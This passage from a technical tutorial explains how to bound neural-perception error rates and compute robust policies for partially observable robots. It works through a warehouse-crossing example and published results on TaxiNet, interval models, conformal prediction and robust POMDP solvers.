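where BetaInv(q; a, b) is the point below which a Beta(a, b) distribution has probability q. Some other formulas give narrower intervals, but they can miss the true value more often than advertised, especially for rates near 0 or 1. Clopper–Pearson intervals never do, whatever the sample size.

Suppose an engineer tests the crossing detector 100 times with the crossing occupied, and it misses 10 times. The 95% interval for the miss rate is 0.049 to 0.176. The robot enters an occupied crossing if the detector misses twice, so the estimated probability of that is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.5%, and the upper bound is 0.5 × 0.176² = 1.6%. With 100 misses in 1,000 trials, the interval would narrow to 0.082 to 0.120, and the upper bound would fall to 0.7%.

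An error that never appears in the data may still be possible. TaxiNet never answered "right" when the plane pointed left, but with 2,101 images, the true rate could still be as high as 0.18%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals, but they ignored transitions that did not occur in their data, and so in effect assumed that such errors are impossible. For such transitions, Scarbro and Mangal's formulas set the lower bound to zero and keep the upper bound.

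If each of nine intervals has a 5% chance of missing its true value, the chance that at least one of them does may be much higher than 5%, but by the union bound it is at most the sum of the individual chances, 45%. To be 95% sure of the whole heading table, an engineer can allow each of the nine intervals a 0.05 / 9, or about 0.6%, chance of missing. This widens the interval for the dangerous 11% entry from about 0.09–0.12 to about 0.09–0.13. Scarbro and Mangal's version has 16 states and 16 observations, so each of its 256 entries would be allowed only a 0.02% chance.

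The union bound holds even if the entries depend on each other, as they do here, because an image counted in one entry of a row can't be counted in another. Scarbro and Mangal note that the bound is therefore conservative, and that treating each row as a whole could give tighter intervals.

The possible observation models are all the Z whose entries lie within their bounds and whose rows sum to 1. This set contains the true model with probability at least 95%. The probability is over the data collection, not over the robot's runs. If many engineers each collected their own images under the same conditions, at least 95% of them would get a set that contains the true model. For the rest, every safety bound computed from their set may be wrong in every run.

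For the crossing, the 1.6% bound depends only on the miss rate, so one 95% interval is enough. The robot's belief also depends on how often the detector reports "occupied" at a clear crossing. If that happened in 10 of 100 trials as well, the belief in "occupied" after two "clear" readings could be anywhere from 0.3% to 4.4%, depending on where the two rates lie within their intervals. (Those are two separate 95% intervals. To be 95% sure of both at once, the engineer would have to widen each of them a little.)

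### When use differs from the data

Intervals protect against an unlucky sample. If the robot meets conditions that the sample did not represent, how much the intervals help depends on what has changed.

A new policy may take the robot to different states, which Scarbro and Mangal call control-based shift. This shift changes the network's overall accuracy. If a new controller kept the plane pointing right, heading accuracy would fall from 70% to 52%. But the entries in the table don't change, because each row describes a single true state, so the intervals still hold. The new policy may, however, more often visit states that have few images and wide intervals. For example, only 398 of TaxiNet's test images show the plane far left.

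This protection holds only if the state includes everything that affects the errors. If the new policy has the warehouse robots work at night, it changes the lighting as well as the places they visit, and the table does not include lighting.

The error rates within each state may also change, which Scarbro and Mangal call deployment shift. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found a large example within the TaxiNet data when they divided the images into bright and dark. The network got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. When the plane was on the centre line and pointing straight, the network recognised this in 964 bright images and answered "centre, left" in 44. In the dark images, it was correct 499 times and answered "centre, left" 621 times.

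Intervals from the combined data do not cover this. A 95% interval for heading accuracy over all 11,108 images runs from about 69% to 71%, far from both 91% and 54%. Watson and colleagues instead made a separate table for each lighting condition, which works if the engineer has thought of the condition and has images of it.

Scarbro and Mangal say that intervals make their model robust to deployment shift, but they count ordinary sampling error as part of that shift. If the error rates really change, the claim is true only if the new rates stay inside the intervals. The width of an interval depends on the number of images, not on how much the world might change, so more data from the same conditions leaves less room for a shift. For example, a million images of sunny taxiways would produce intervals so narrow that they would give almost no protection against different error rates at dusk.

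Finally, successive errors may be correlated even if every entry in the table is right. For comparison, Watson and colleagues included a "pooled" model that redraws the light at random at every step, whereas real darkness persists from one step to the next. If the average accuracies applied in every state, the probability of five wrong headings in a row would be about 2% in the dark, but only about 0.2% at the combined error rate of 30%.

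If the true model is somewhere in the set and stays the same throughout a run (a fixed deviation), successive errors in an unchanging state are still independent, so the intervals offer no protection against correlated errors. Scarbro and Mangal let the model change at every step within the intervals (a varying deviation), which covers some correlation, as long as the probability of each error, given everything that has happened before, stays inside its interval. A smeared lens that hides the other robot every time does not meet this condition, because after one miss the probability of another is 1, above the upper bound of 0.176. The robot could then enter an occupied crossing in up to 8.8% of attempts, not 1.6%.

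A more direct remedy is to count pairs of readings. If both readings miss in 1 of 100 pairs taken at an occupied crossing, the 95% upper bound on a double miss is 0.054, and the robot enters an occupied crossing in at most 2.7% of attempts. This bound is weaker than 1.6%, but it does not assume the two errors are independent. The engineer has to leave the same interval between the readings as the robot will in use, and collect the pairs on separate occasions.

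The same counting method works for the two robots that carry a load together, if both detectors record at the same moment. Low sun raised their rate of joint misses from 0.01 to 0.02, and 100 joint recordings are too few to detect that difference. With 1,000 recordings and 10 joint misses, the upper bound is 0.018, just low enough to rule out 0.02. Checking that a team's errors are independent therefore takes far more data than checking each sensor.

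### Wider intervals and new data

Two papers from 2025 deal with parts of this problem. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) address variation within a class. Their example is a car that brakes when a network detects an obstacle ahead. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each bin, with a union bound over the bins. Each interval covers only the average rate in its bin, and a car may spend most of its time at the end of the bin where the network performs worst.

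So they widen the Clopper–Pearson interval. They fit a logistic regression to the detection rate as a function of distance, measure how much the fitted curve rises or falls within the bin, and add that amount to both sides of the interval. In their synthetic test, the detection rate is 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres, so a bin covering this range adds 24 percentage points to each side. A 5-metre bin in the middle adds only 12, but it contains fewer images, so its Clopper–Pearson interval is wider to begin with. An engineer has to choose a bin width that balances these two effects.

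The guarantee requires the fitted curve to vary at least as much within each bin as the true detection rate does. Cleaveland and colleagues assume this and leave its theoretical study to future work. A network with a blind spot at one distance could violate the assumption, because a smooth curve would not capture the drop in detection rate there.

They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the object detector YOLO11 and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To build the model, they recorded 181,000 images in 500 runs at a constant 6 metres per second. In 500 separate test runs, the car approached at 20 metres per second and braked on its own, and it crashed in 330 of them. At every bin width, the range of safety probabilities computed from their model contained the measured safety rate. The results from a model that used plain frequencies without confidence intervals never contained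 it, and those from a model without the extra widening did so only for small bins.

This is a test on new data, and the change of speed and control makes it a fair test of control-based shift. It does not test changed error rates, because the simulator and the obstacle were the same. The intervals were also probably too narrow. Clopper–Pearson treats each image as an independent trial, but each run supplied about 360 images, or one for every 0.6 metres of road, so neighbouring images must have looked almost the same.

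Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, ask whether a model built in one environment still applies in another. They build an interval model from recorded runs in the original environment and compute the worst-case probability of failure over all the models it allows. They then take a prior distribution over possible models of the new environment, update it with runs collected there, and compute the probability that the new model lies inside the old intervals. If it does, the probability of failure in the new environment is no higher than the computed worst case.

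Suppose the robot moves to another warehouse, and the engineer tests the detector another 100 times at an occupied crossing, starting from a flat prior over the miss rate. If the detector misses 10 times again, the new miss rate has about a 97% probability of lying between 0.049 and 0.176, and the 1.6% bound is still well supported. If it misses 20 times, that probability falls to about 24%, and the engineer should build a new model.

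Peper and colleagues tested their method on a synthetic waypoint-following task and on a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley, with a network estimating the car's position from images. They report that the check reliably distinguished environments like the original from shifted ones. This makes it the most useful method here for dealing with deployment shift, but it requires someone to collect runs in the new environment and record the true states along with the network's estimates. The result also depends on the prior when data is scarce, and it applies only to the conditions under which the new data was collected, so a check based only on morning runs cannot detect a problem with the evening sun.

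### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives each image a set of possible answers rather than a probability for each answer. For a blurred picture of the taxiway, the set might be "straight or left". The engineer chooses how often the set must contain the correct answer, say 90% of the time.

The method needs a score for how badly an answer fits an image, such as 1 minus the network's confidence in that answer. The engineer takes 99 labelled images, computes the score of the correct answer for each, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The 90th score becomes the threshold. For a new image, the set contains every answer with a score no higher than the threshold.

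This works if the 99 old images and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every order of the 100 is equally likely. The score of the new image's true answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it falls within the first 90 with probability 90%. Ties can only raise this figure. The argument holds for any network, though a bad one produces larger sets.

A changed policy can break exchangeability, because the images a robot sees depend on where its actions have taken it. Suppose the crossing detector's sets contain the truth 99% of the time when the crossing is clear and 81% of the time when it is occupied. If the engineer calibrated on an equal mix, coverage is 90%, as guaranteed. If a new policy sends the robot to crossings that are occupied nine times in ten, coverage drops to 83%. A table with one row per state would still be correct, because the detector has not changed.

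Even before the policy changes, the 90% coverage is an average, and coverage is 81% at an occupied crossing, where an error is dangerous.

Scarbro and Mangal note that others have corrected conformal methods for several kinds of distribution shift, and they accept that a changed policy alone does not rule these methods out. Their main objection is that a prediction set does not provide the probabilities Z(o | s) that a belief update needs. An engineer could treat the set itself as the observation and count how often each set appears in each state, but that means building a table again. An advantage of conformal prediction is that it can use one pool of images, while a table needs enough images for every state.

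In Scarbro and Mangal's TaxiNet comparison, a runtime filter based on high-confidence conformal sets failed less often than their interval-based filters but left most runs stuck. They assumed no distribution shift, so the comparison does not show what happens when exchangeability fails.

### Observation models that depend on viewpoint

Instead of widening the intervals around an average, a modeller can include more of what causes the errors. Indelman (2025), in *Robot Safety in Partially Observable Domains*, a workshop talk, describes a semantic observation model, in which the observation is a classifier's answer about what an object is. The probability of each answer depends on the object's class and on the robot's viewpoint relative to it:

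Z(answer | class, relative viewpoint)

Suppose the crossing detector misses a robot seen from the side 2% of the time and one seen end-on 18% of the time. If both views are equally common, it misses 10% overall, as before. Two readings from the same spot share a viewpoint, so both miss with probability 0.5 × 0.02² + 0.5 × 0.18² = 0.0164, and the robot enters an occupied crossing in 0.8% of attempts. If it moves between the readings and gets one view of each kind, both miss with probability 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.0036, and it enters an occupied crossing in only 0.2% of attempts. The simple table gives a planner no reason to move. As with the smeared lens, including the cause of the errors, here the viewpoint, in the model removes one source of correlation.

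The robot now has to estimate each object's class and position at the same time. Indelman calls this joint estimate a hybrid belief, because classes are discrete and positions are continuous. Class and position estimates depend on each other, since the same classifier output may suggest one class when the object is seen from the front and another when it is seen from the side. The number of possible class combinations grows quickly, and ten objects with five possible classes each give almost ten million. Robots usually cannot track them all, and Indelman asks how dropping some of them affects safety.

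Estimating a separate miss rate for each viewpoint also takes more data. If an engineer divides the 100 trials at the occupied crossing among eight viewing directions, each gets about 12. One miss in 12 trials gives a 95% interval for the miss rate from 0.002 to 0.38, which is much too wide to show that any direction is safe.

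## Computing a policy for a range of observation models

After 100 test readings at an occupied crossing, the engineer has an estimated miss rate of 0.1 and an interval from 0.049 to 0.176. Suppose the warehouse allows the robot to enter an occupied crossing in at most 1% of attempts. Under the two-reading rule, the robot does so in 0.5% of attempts if the miss rate is 0.1, but in 1.6% if it is 0.176, which exceeds the limit. The engineer needs a robust policy, which here means one that meets the limit at every miss rate in the interval.

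The simplest fix is to have the robot enter only after three "clear" readings. It then enters an occupied crossing in at most 0.5 × 0.176³ = 0.27% of attempts. But the third reading adds another chance of a false alarm, so the robot enters a clear crossing 73% of the time instead of 81%.

| "Clear" readings required | Attempts that enter an occupied crossing, at worst | Clear crossings entered | Expected reward at miss rate 0.1 | Expected reward at miss rate 0.176 |
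|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.6% | 81% | 2.05 | 0.96 |
| Three | 0.27% | 73% | 1.69 | 1.41 |
| Four | 0.05% | 66% | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The rewards use the earlier payoffs of 10 for getting across, −100 for entering while the crossing is occupied and −1 per reading. A designer who trusts the estimate of 0.1 will choose two readings. One who wants the best worst case will choose three, and loses about 0.4 points per attempt if the estimate was right after all. (The table keeps the false-alarm rate at 0.1. If that could also be 0.176, the three-reading rule might enter only 56% of clear crossings.)

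The same repair works for the two robots that carry a load. If each takes one reading and their errors are independent, their worst case is also 1.6%. It falls to 0.27% if one of them takes two readings.

Extra readings don't help against an error that repeats, such as one caused by a smear on the lens, so the worst case stays at 8.8%.

### The game against nature

A robust POMDP has a set 𝓜 of possible models instead of a single one, and scores each policy π by its worst result over the set. The best robust policy achieves

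max over π of min over M in 𝓜 of J(π, M)

where J(π, M) is the expected reward of policy π when M is the true model. Researchers treat the minimum as the move of an imaginary opponent, called "nature", who picks the model that hurts the policy most. Nature stands for the designer's ignorance and need not correspond to anyone who wishes the robot harm. If the true model is in the set, the robot will do at least as well on average as it does against nature.

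Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, proved that two robust POMDPs with the same states, actions and intervals can have different best values if they have different rules for how nature chooses probabilities from those intervals.

Nature may pick the unknown probabilities once or at every step, and Bovy and colleagues use a delivery drone to show why both versions make sense. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown probability that stays the same, so nature should pick once. Wind changes during the flight, so nature should be able to pick again at each step. In cases in between, nature can try different values for a while before it has to commit to one.

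If the robot sees the full state and nature's choices for different states and actions are independent, the two versions give the same value for a fixed number of steps or a discounted reward. The robot then needs no memory, and nature gains nothing by changing its choice between steps. Under partial observability the robot needs memory, and nature can lower the value by changing its choice. In a small example by Bovy and colleagues, the best value is 66⅔ if nature picks once and 65½ if it picks at every step.

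At the crossing, the difference can determine whether a policy passes. Suppose that before each attempt, a technician puts a dummy robot in the crossing and the real robot takes three test readings. If its detector misses the dummy in any of them, the real robot stays away. Otherwise, the technician removes the dummy and the real robot applies the two-reading rule as usual.

- If nature picks once, a detector with a miss rate of 0.176 passes the test with probability 0.824³ = 0.56. The robot then enters an occupied crossing in 0.56 × 1.55% = 0.87% of attempts, which meets the limit.
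- If nature picks at every step, it can use 0.049 during the test and 0.176 afterwards. The detector passes with probability 0.86, and the robot enters an occupied crossing in 1.3% of attempts, which does not.

**Are nature's choices for different states independent?** If they are, the set is called rectangular. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines a set as (s, a)-rectangular if it splits into separate sets for each pair of a state and an action, with no constraint linking them. If the technician puts the dummy in a side aisle instead of the crossing, the model has a different state for the test. Under rectangularity, nature can then pick 0.049 for the aisle and 0.176 for the crossing, even if it picks only once, and the figure is 1.3% again. To benefit from the test, the engineer has to add the constraint that one detector has the same miss rate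 in both places, which makes the set non-rectangular.

The best value the robot can guarantee depends on whether nature sees its last action before setting the unknown probabilities. Suppose the robot can read the crossing from the east or the west, and the sun dazzles it on one side, where the miss rate is 0.176 instead of 0.049. If nature places the sun after seeing which side the robot has chosen, every reading has a miss rate of 0.176. If nature must place the sun first, the robot can choose a side by coin toss and get an average miss rate of 0.1125. In an example by Bovy and colleagues, where one unknown probability affects two actions in opposite ways, the best value is 30 if nature sees the action and 150 if it does not. The real sun doesn't react to what the robot chooses, but an attacker who dazzles the robot with a lamp might.

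Published methods often leave these rules unstated. Bovy and colleagues classified six earlier approaches and found that four let nature choose at every step after seeing the action, while two had it choose once, in advance. One of the four, by Saghafian (2018), describes the true model as unknown but fixed, then solves the problem for a model that can change. An engineer who is unsure which rules apply can let nature choose at every step after seeing the last action. This nature can make any choice a more restricted one could, so a policy that passes against it also passes against the others.

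### Moving the uncertainty from readings to transitions

Many solvers for robust POMDPs accept uncertainty only in the transition model, and require each state to produce one known observation. This seems to rule out an uncertain detector, but Bovy and colleagues show how to convert one. The trick is to make the reading part of the state. Each new state is a pair ⟨s, o⟩ of an old state and the reading that came with it, and the new transition model is

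T′(⟨s′, o′⟩ | ⟨s, o⟩, a) = T(s′ | s, a) Z(o′ | s′, a)

In state ⟨s′, o′⟩ the robot always receives o′. The detector's miss rate is now the probability of moving to the state ⟨occupied, "clear"⟩, so the interval on that rate applies to a transition probability.

The number of states is multiplied by the number of observations. The crossing grows from 2 states to 4, and the TaxiNet model from the last section, which has 16 states and 16 observations, grows to 256 states. For a team of five robots with ten possible readings each, every original state becomes 100,000 states.

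The conversion also affects rectangularity. The miss rate now appears in several places, because the robot can take its next reading from ⟨occupied, "clear"⟩ or from ⟨occupied, "occupied"⟩. Bovy and colleagues keep it as one shared variable, so their conversion is exact. A solver that then assumes (s, a)-rectangularity lets nature use a different miss rate after each previous reading. This can only make the worst case worse, so the bound stays valid, but the engineer may be paying for protection against a detector that could not exist. (For the three-reading rule there is no difference, since 0.176 is the worst choice everywhere.)

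### How hard the game is

Two papers from 2026 show that robust POMDPs are the same problem as partially observable stochastic games between two opponents. Both papers assume (s, a)-rectangularity and let nature choose the probabilities at every step. Each set of allowed probabilities must also be a polytope (a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners), which is what intervals produce.

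*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) converts a robust POMDP into a partially observable stochastic game. After the robot chooses an action, the opponent chooses a corner of the set for that state and action. For the detector at an occupied crossing, the corners are the miss rates 0.049 and 0.176. The opponent can produce any rate in between by choosing between the two at random. Latha and colleagues also convert games back into robust POMDPs, so each result about one model holds for the other.

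The conversion is linear in the size of the model, but that size includes a list of every corner. A row with 16 intervals can have about 100,000 corners, so a small confusion matrix may produce a very large game.

The paper covers goals written in temporal logic, such as "never enter an occupied crossing" or "keep returning to the charging dock". An algorithm can determine whether the robot has a policy that never breaks a safety rule, whatever nature does, but the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst case takes exponential time. If the rule allows a probability of failure, such as 1%, and sets no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable. This is also true for an ordinary POMDP, so uncertainty about the model is not the cause.

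*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) proves the same equivalence for rewards. The conversion preserves the whole probability distribution of the reward, apart from a constant scale factor, so it also works for risk measures such as conditional value-at-risk, the average reward over the worst runs. At a miss rate of 0.176, the worst 1% of runs average −102 under the two-reading rule, because all of them are collisions, and about −30 under the three-reading rule. The expected rewards of the two rules differ much less, at 0.96 and 1.41 respectively.

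If the number of steps is fixed, it is decidable whether the robot can guarantee a given level of reward, although the problem is PSPACE-hard. If the number of steps is unlimited, the problem is undecidable for total reward and for long-run average reward. For discounted reward, an algorithm can approximate the best value to any desired precision. Practical solvers therefore look for a good policy with limited memory and then compute its worst-case reward exactly.

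### Finding the worst model, then improving the policy

Two recent methods do this by alternating between the players. They fix the policy and find the model that hurts it most, then fix that model and improve the policy, and repeat. (Kraske and colleagues leave the policy as it is and measure how much error it tolerates.)

Both methods use finite-state controllers, which only have to track their current node. This is convenient because intervals leave the robot with a range of possible beliefs instead of a single one.

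Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, work with intervals. Once the controller is fixed, the robot and its surroundings form a Markov chain whose probabilities nature can still adjust. If x is a pair of a true state and a memory node, its worst-case value satisfies

V(x) = R(x) + min over allowed T of Σ_x′ T(x′ | x) V(x′)

To find the worst case for each x, the method gives every successor its lower-bound probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst successors first, up to their upper bounds. Repeating this calculation until the values settle gives a bound that holds for every model in the set. The method then picks a worst-case model, trains a recurrent neural network (one with memory) to act well in it, and extracts a new controller from the network. The new controller may be no better than the last, but the method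 evaluates every controller exactly and keeps the best.

This method requires every lower bound to be above zero, unless the transition is impossible. The intervals for errors that never appeared in the test data start at zero, so the engineer has to replace that zero with a tiny positive number. Marking these transitions as impossible would remove the errors from the model.

Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, replace the intervals with a finite list of models, one of which is true. Nature picks from the list once, at the start. Their algorithm, rfPG, runs as follows:

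1. Solve a small sample of the models to decide how many memory nodes the controller should have.
2. Merge the parts that the models have in common, so that the computer stores each of them only once.
3. Find the model in which the current controller does worst. A verification tool called PAYNT searches the merged structure, so it doesn't have to try every model separately.
4. If this worst-case value is the best so far, save the controller.
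5. Change the controller's probabilities of choosing each action and each next node in ten small steps, each in the direction that most improves its value in the worst model. Go back to step 3, and stop when time runs out.

At the crossing, the list could contain miss rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.176. The search starts from the two-reading rule and returns 0.176, where the rule is worth 0.96. Adding a third reading raises the value there to 1.41. In general, a change that helps in one model may make another the worst, so rfPG saves the best controller it finds along the way. It cannot guarantee that no better one exists.

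In a small grid example, a robot has to reach an exit while wind pushes it south, and an obstacle stands in one of three places. The robot can't see its position, only whether its current row contains the obstacle. A controller designed for one obstacle position hits the obstacle at least once per run, on average, in at least one of the other two positions. With only two memory nodes, rfPG's controller identifies the obstacle's position and hits the obstacle with a probability of at most about 2%.

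The main experiments used six benchmarks, with between 81 and about 131,000 models each. The competing methods could not handle the full lists, so Galesloot and colleagues gave every method ten models and one hour, then tested the resulting controllers on the full list. They repeated this with ten different selections. They also ran rfPG on the full lists. Here are the worst-case values for one selection from an obstacle-avoidance benchmark with about 12,000 models, where higher is better:

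| How the controller was found | Worst of the ten models | Worst of all models |
|---|---|---|
| Solve each of the ten separately, keep the most robust controller | −180 | −284 |
| Optimise the average over the ten | −173 | −230 |
| rfPG on the ten | −149 | −220 |
| rfPG on all models | not reported | −206 |

On the largest benchmark, the best competing method achieved 64% of rfPG's score. When a random choice replaced the search for the worst model, rfPG's results on that benchmark became much worse and fluctuated widely.

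The method was not the best on every benchmark. On a benchmark with 140 models, a conventional solver that optimised the average scored 7% higher than rfPG. On another with 1,600 models, rfPG scored 23% higher when it trained on ten models than when it trained on all of them, presumably because it could take more improvement steps in the hour. The search for the worst model seems most useful when the list is too long for a small sample to represent.

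These results concern computation and are not evidence that a robot is safe. In Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025), Galesloot notes that the tests were simulations with discrete states, and that real deployment will involve continuous ones. The guarantee also covers only the models on the list. If the true miss rate is 0.14 and the list goes from 0.1 to 0.176, someone must still show that no rate in between gives a worse result than the listed ones. This is easy at the crossing, because the danger always rises with the miss rate.

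### Is a worst-case policy too cautious?

Robust policies are often criticized for giving up too much performance to guard against models that will never occur. Galesloot and colleagues make this criticism of methods that combine rectangularity with a nature that picks a model at every step, because the environment can then change completely from one step to the next. They have nature pick once instead. Whether that is justified depends on the fault. A crookedly mounted camera stays crooked for the whole run, but a lens can get dirty between the test with the dummy and the crossing.

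More test data can also reduce the caution needed. With 1,000 test readings instead of 100 and the same proportion of misses, the two-reading rule meets the limit at 0.7%. The third reading is therefore needed only because the detector was tested just 100 times.

A better policy may also help. Under the three-reading rule, the robot gives up at the first "occupied" reading, so it turns away from many clear crossings. If it instead keeps reading until one answer leads by three, it enters 99.9% of clear crossings and still enters an occupied one in at most 0.48% of attempts. It needs about 3.7 readings on average instead of 1.9, so it takes longer to decide. This policy also relies even more on the errors being independent.

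Some designers would assign a probability to each miss rate and choose the policy that does best on average, rather than plan for the worst case. Starting from a flat prior, 10 misses in 100 trials give the two-reading rule an average probability of 0.63% of entering an occupied crossing, so it meets the safety limit without a third reading. Averaging is a reasonable way to maximise deliveries, but a poor way to enforce a safety limit when every robot in the fleet has the same detector. If that detector's miss rate is 0.176, every robot exceeds the limit, and none has a better detector to bring the fleet's average down.

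If the danger is a real attacker, the designer can limit what the attacker knows. In *Secure Control under Partial Observability with Temporal Logic Constraints*, Ramasubramanian, Clark and colleagues (2019) give the defender and the attacker separate, noisy observations of the state and a finite-state controller each. The attacker also knows the policy that the defender has committed to. An attacker who can't tell when the crossing is occupied can't time its interference to those moments, so the defender can be less cautious than against an attacker who sees everything.

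However, Ramasubramanian and colleagues assume that the defender knows how many memory nodes the adversary's controller has. They consider this reasonable, but a warehouse operator would have no obvious way to find out, and the analysis would not cover an attacker with more memory than assumed. Their procedure also looks for controllers that achieve the goal with a probability above zero, a much weaker requirement than keeping the robot out of an occupied crossing in 99% of attempts.

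## Measuring how much observation error a policy tolerates

Computing a robust policy requires an interval for every error rate, and designers often don't have these intervals. For example, nobody may know how far the camera's calibration will drift in a year of use. The policy may also already be finished, perhaps written by hand. A designer can then ask instead how wrong the observation model can be before the policy becomes unacceptable.

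Kraske and colleagues call this the policy observation robustness problem. The engineer supplies a finite-state controller, the nominal observation model Z₀ and the largest acceptable loss Δ in expected reward. The answer is the largest deviation δ for which

V(Z₀) − V(Z′) ≤ Δ for every Z′ with |Z′(o | s′, a) − Z₀(o | s′, a)| ≤ δ

where V(Z) is the policy's expected reward when Z is the true observation model. All the probabilities may shift by up to δ at once, as long as each row still sums to 1.

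### Margins at the crossing

To express the warehouse's 1% limit as a loss, the engineer can set the reward to −1 for entering an occupied crossing and 0 otherwise, with no discount. The expected reward is then the negative of the probability of failure. For a rule that requires n "clear" readings, δ is the largest number that satisfies 0.5 × (0.1 + δ)ⁿ ≤ 0.01.

| "Clear" readings required | Failures at the nominal miss rate of 0.1 | Highest miss rate within the limit | Margin δ |
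|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.5% | 0.141 | 0.041 |
| Three | 0.05% | 0.271 | 0.171 |
| Four | 0.005% | 0.376 | 0.276 |

After 100 test readings, the upper bound on the miss rate was 0.176, which is 0.076 above the nominal rate. This difference exceeds the two-reading rule's margin but is well within the three-reading rule's. The engineer can compute these margins before testing and use them to work out how many test readings each rule needs.

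Whether δ keeps the robot within the limit depends on the choice of reward. If the engineer keeps the ordinary payoffs of 10, −100 and −1 and accepts losing half the expected reward, the two-reading rule has a δ of 0.048. But at a miss rate of 0.148, the robot enters an occupied crossing in 1.1% of attempts, which exceeds the limit.

### Finding δ by bisection

Every observation model within 0.03 of the nominal one is also within 0.05 of it. Raising δ therefore only adds models to the set, so the worst-case reward cannot rise. If a policy fails at one value of δ, it also fails at every larger value.

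The search can therefore halve the range of δ at each step. For the two-reading rule, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 all fail. At 0.03125 the worst case is 0.86%, which passes, so the search continues between 0.03125 and 0.0625. After 24 halvings, it has found δ to within 10⁻⁷. The algorithm, Robust Interval Search, returns the lower end of the final range, which has passed the check.

Each check needs the worst-case reward for one value of δ. The controller and the POMDP again combine into a Markov chain, and δ turns some of its probabilities into intervals. Only the detector is uncertain, so these intervals must not let the transition probabilities in T vary. The obvious construction, which puts an interval around each product of T and Z, would allow this. If the other robot leaves the crossing with probability 0.2 between readings, for example, the worst-case calculation could use a lower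 value.

Kraske and colleagues therefore split each step in two. First the state changes according to the exact probabilities in T. Then the reading moves the controller to its next node, with a probability that may differ from the nominal one by up to δ. Each half-step has discount √γ, so a full step still has discount γ. For the crossing, the resulting chain has 16 states plus a starting state. The same calculation as in pessimistic planning gives the worst case.

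The published definition puts a single interval of ±δ around the combined probability of all readings that lead to the same node. If two readings lead to one node and two to another, each reading's probability can shift by δ, so a node's combined probability can shift by 2δ, which is outside that interval. An engineer with four or more possible readings should give each reading its own interval.

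### Fixed and varying deviations

The two-reading rule has a margin of 0.041 whether deviations are fixed or varying, because the highest miss rate is the worst choice for both readings.

If the robot must first pass the technician's test with the dummy, the margins become 0.096 for a fixed deviation and 0.052 for a varying one.

In the varying case, the observation model may depend on the entire history. Kraske and colleagues prove that it only needs to depend on the current memory node, because the controller behaves the same way from there on, however it reached that node. A linear program then gives the worst case, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

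In the fixed case, the same miss rate must apply at every node, so the solver works with a formula such as 0.5p² instead of 0.5p₁p₂ and has to track every shared p. Kraske and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this unless P = NP, and that the running time grows at most exponentially with the number of shared parameters. Their solver first treats each occurrence of a parameter as independent, which gives a pessimistic bound, then splits the parameter range into smaller pieces until the bound is tight enough.

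Varying deviations include all fixed ones, so an engineer can compute the tolerance for varying deviations, which takes less computation, and use it as a safe lower bound on the tolerance for fixed ones.

A simplified rover problem shows how the two can differ. A rover reaches a sandy corridor and measures the size of the grains and then their texture, each with 99% accuracy. It can cross sand that is large and smooth or small and angular, but gets stuck in the other two kinds. Crossing is worth 1, taking a detour 0.9 and getting stuck 0.

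Suppose the sand is large and angular. The rover drives into it if it measures the size correctly but then wrongly reads "smooth", or if it misreads the size as small and then correctly reads "angular". A fixed deviation that makes "smooth" more likely also makes "angular" less likely, so only a varying deviation can make both cases worse at once. With the nominal sensors, the policy is worth 0.940. At δ = 0.1, its worst-case value is 0.852 for fixed deviations and 0.847 for varying ones. The worst-case loss reaches 10% at δ = 0.108 for fixed deviations and at δ = 0.101 for varying ones.

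The difference in computing time is much larger. Kraske and colleagues ran both versions on a desktop computer, setting the acceptable loss at 10%. In RockSample, one of their benchmarks, a robot checks rocks on a grid with a sensor and collects the valuable ones.

| Problem | States in the two-step chain | Time, varying deviation | Time, fixed deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 3 by 3 | 1,899 | 1.4 s | 1.5 s |
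| RockSample, 5 by 5, five rocks | 33,643 | 1.7 s | 121 s |
| RockSample, 7 by 7 | 376,381 | 351 s | 12,487 s |
| RockSample, 8 by 8 | 1,540,191 | 1,844 s | not reported |
| Tiger, 3 steps | 145 | 0.002 s | 1.2 s |
| Tiger, 5 steps | 385 | 0.006 s | 277 s |
| Tiger, 6 steps | 729 | 0.013 s | out of memory |

The comparison is rough because the times for fixed deviations leave out some overhead and the two RockSample columns use different horizons. The two versions returned the same δ to four decimal places on the Tiger problems that both solved. The five-step Tiger problem has few states but eight parameters that matter, while the RockSample problems have only two, so the number of states does not explain why the fixed version is slow on Tiger.

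### Fragile and tolerant policies

The same loss can correspond to very different values of δ. These are the results for near-optimal controllers under varying deviations:

| Acceptable loss | δ for Tiger | δ for RockSample (5 by 5, three rocks) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0031 | 0.1413 |
| 25% | 0.0149 | 0.7063 |
| 45% | 0.0260 | 1 |
| 85% | 0.0469 | 1 |

As a check, Kraske and colleagues sampled 100,000 observation models at the extremes of each range, and none lost more than the calculation predicted.

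Tiger is fragile because opening the wrong door carries such a large penalty. The controller that waits for a lead of two opens the wrong door 3.02% of the time and earns about 4 points per door after the listening penalty. If the probability of mishearing rises by 0.0031, it opens the wrong door 3.17% of the time. Each wrong door lowers the score by 110 points, so the average falls by 0.16 points per door, or 4%. Extra listening and the discount account for most of the rest of the 5% loss.

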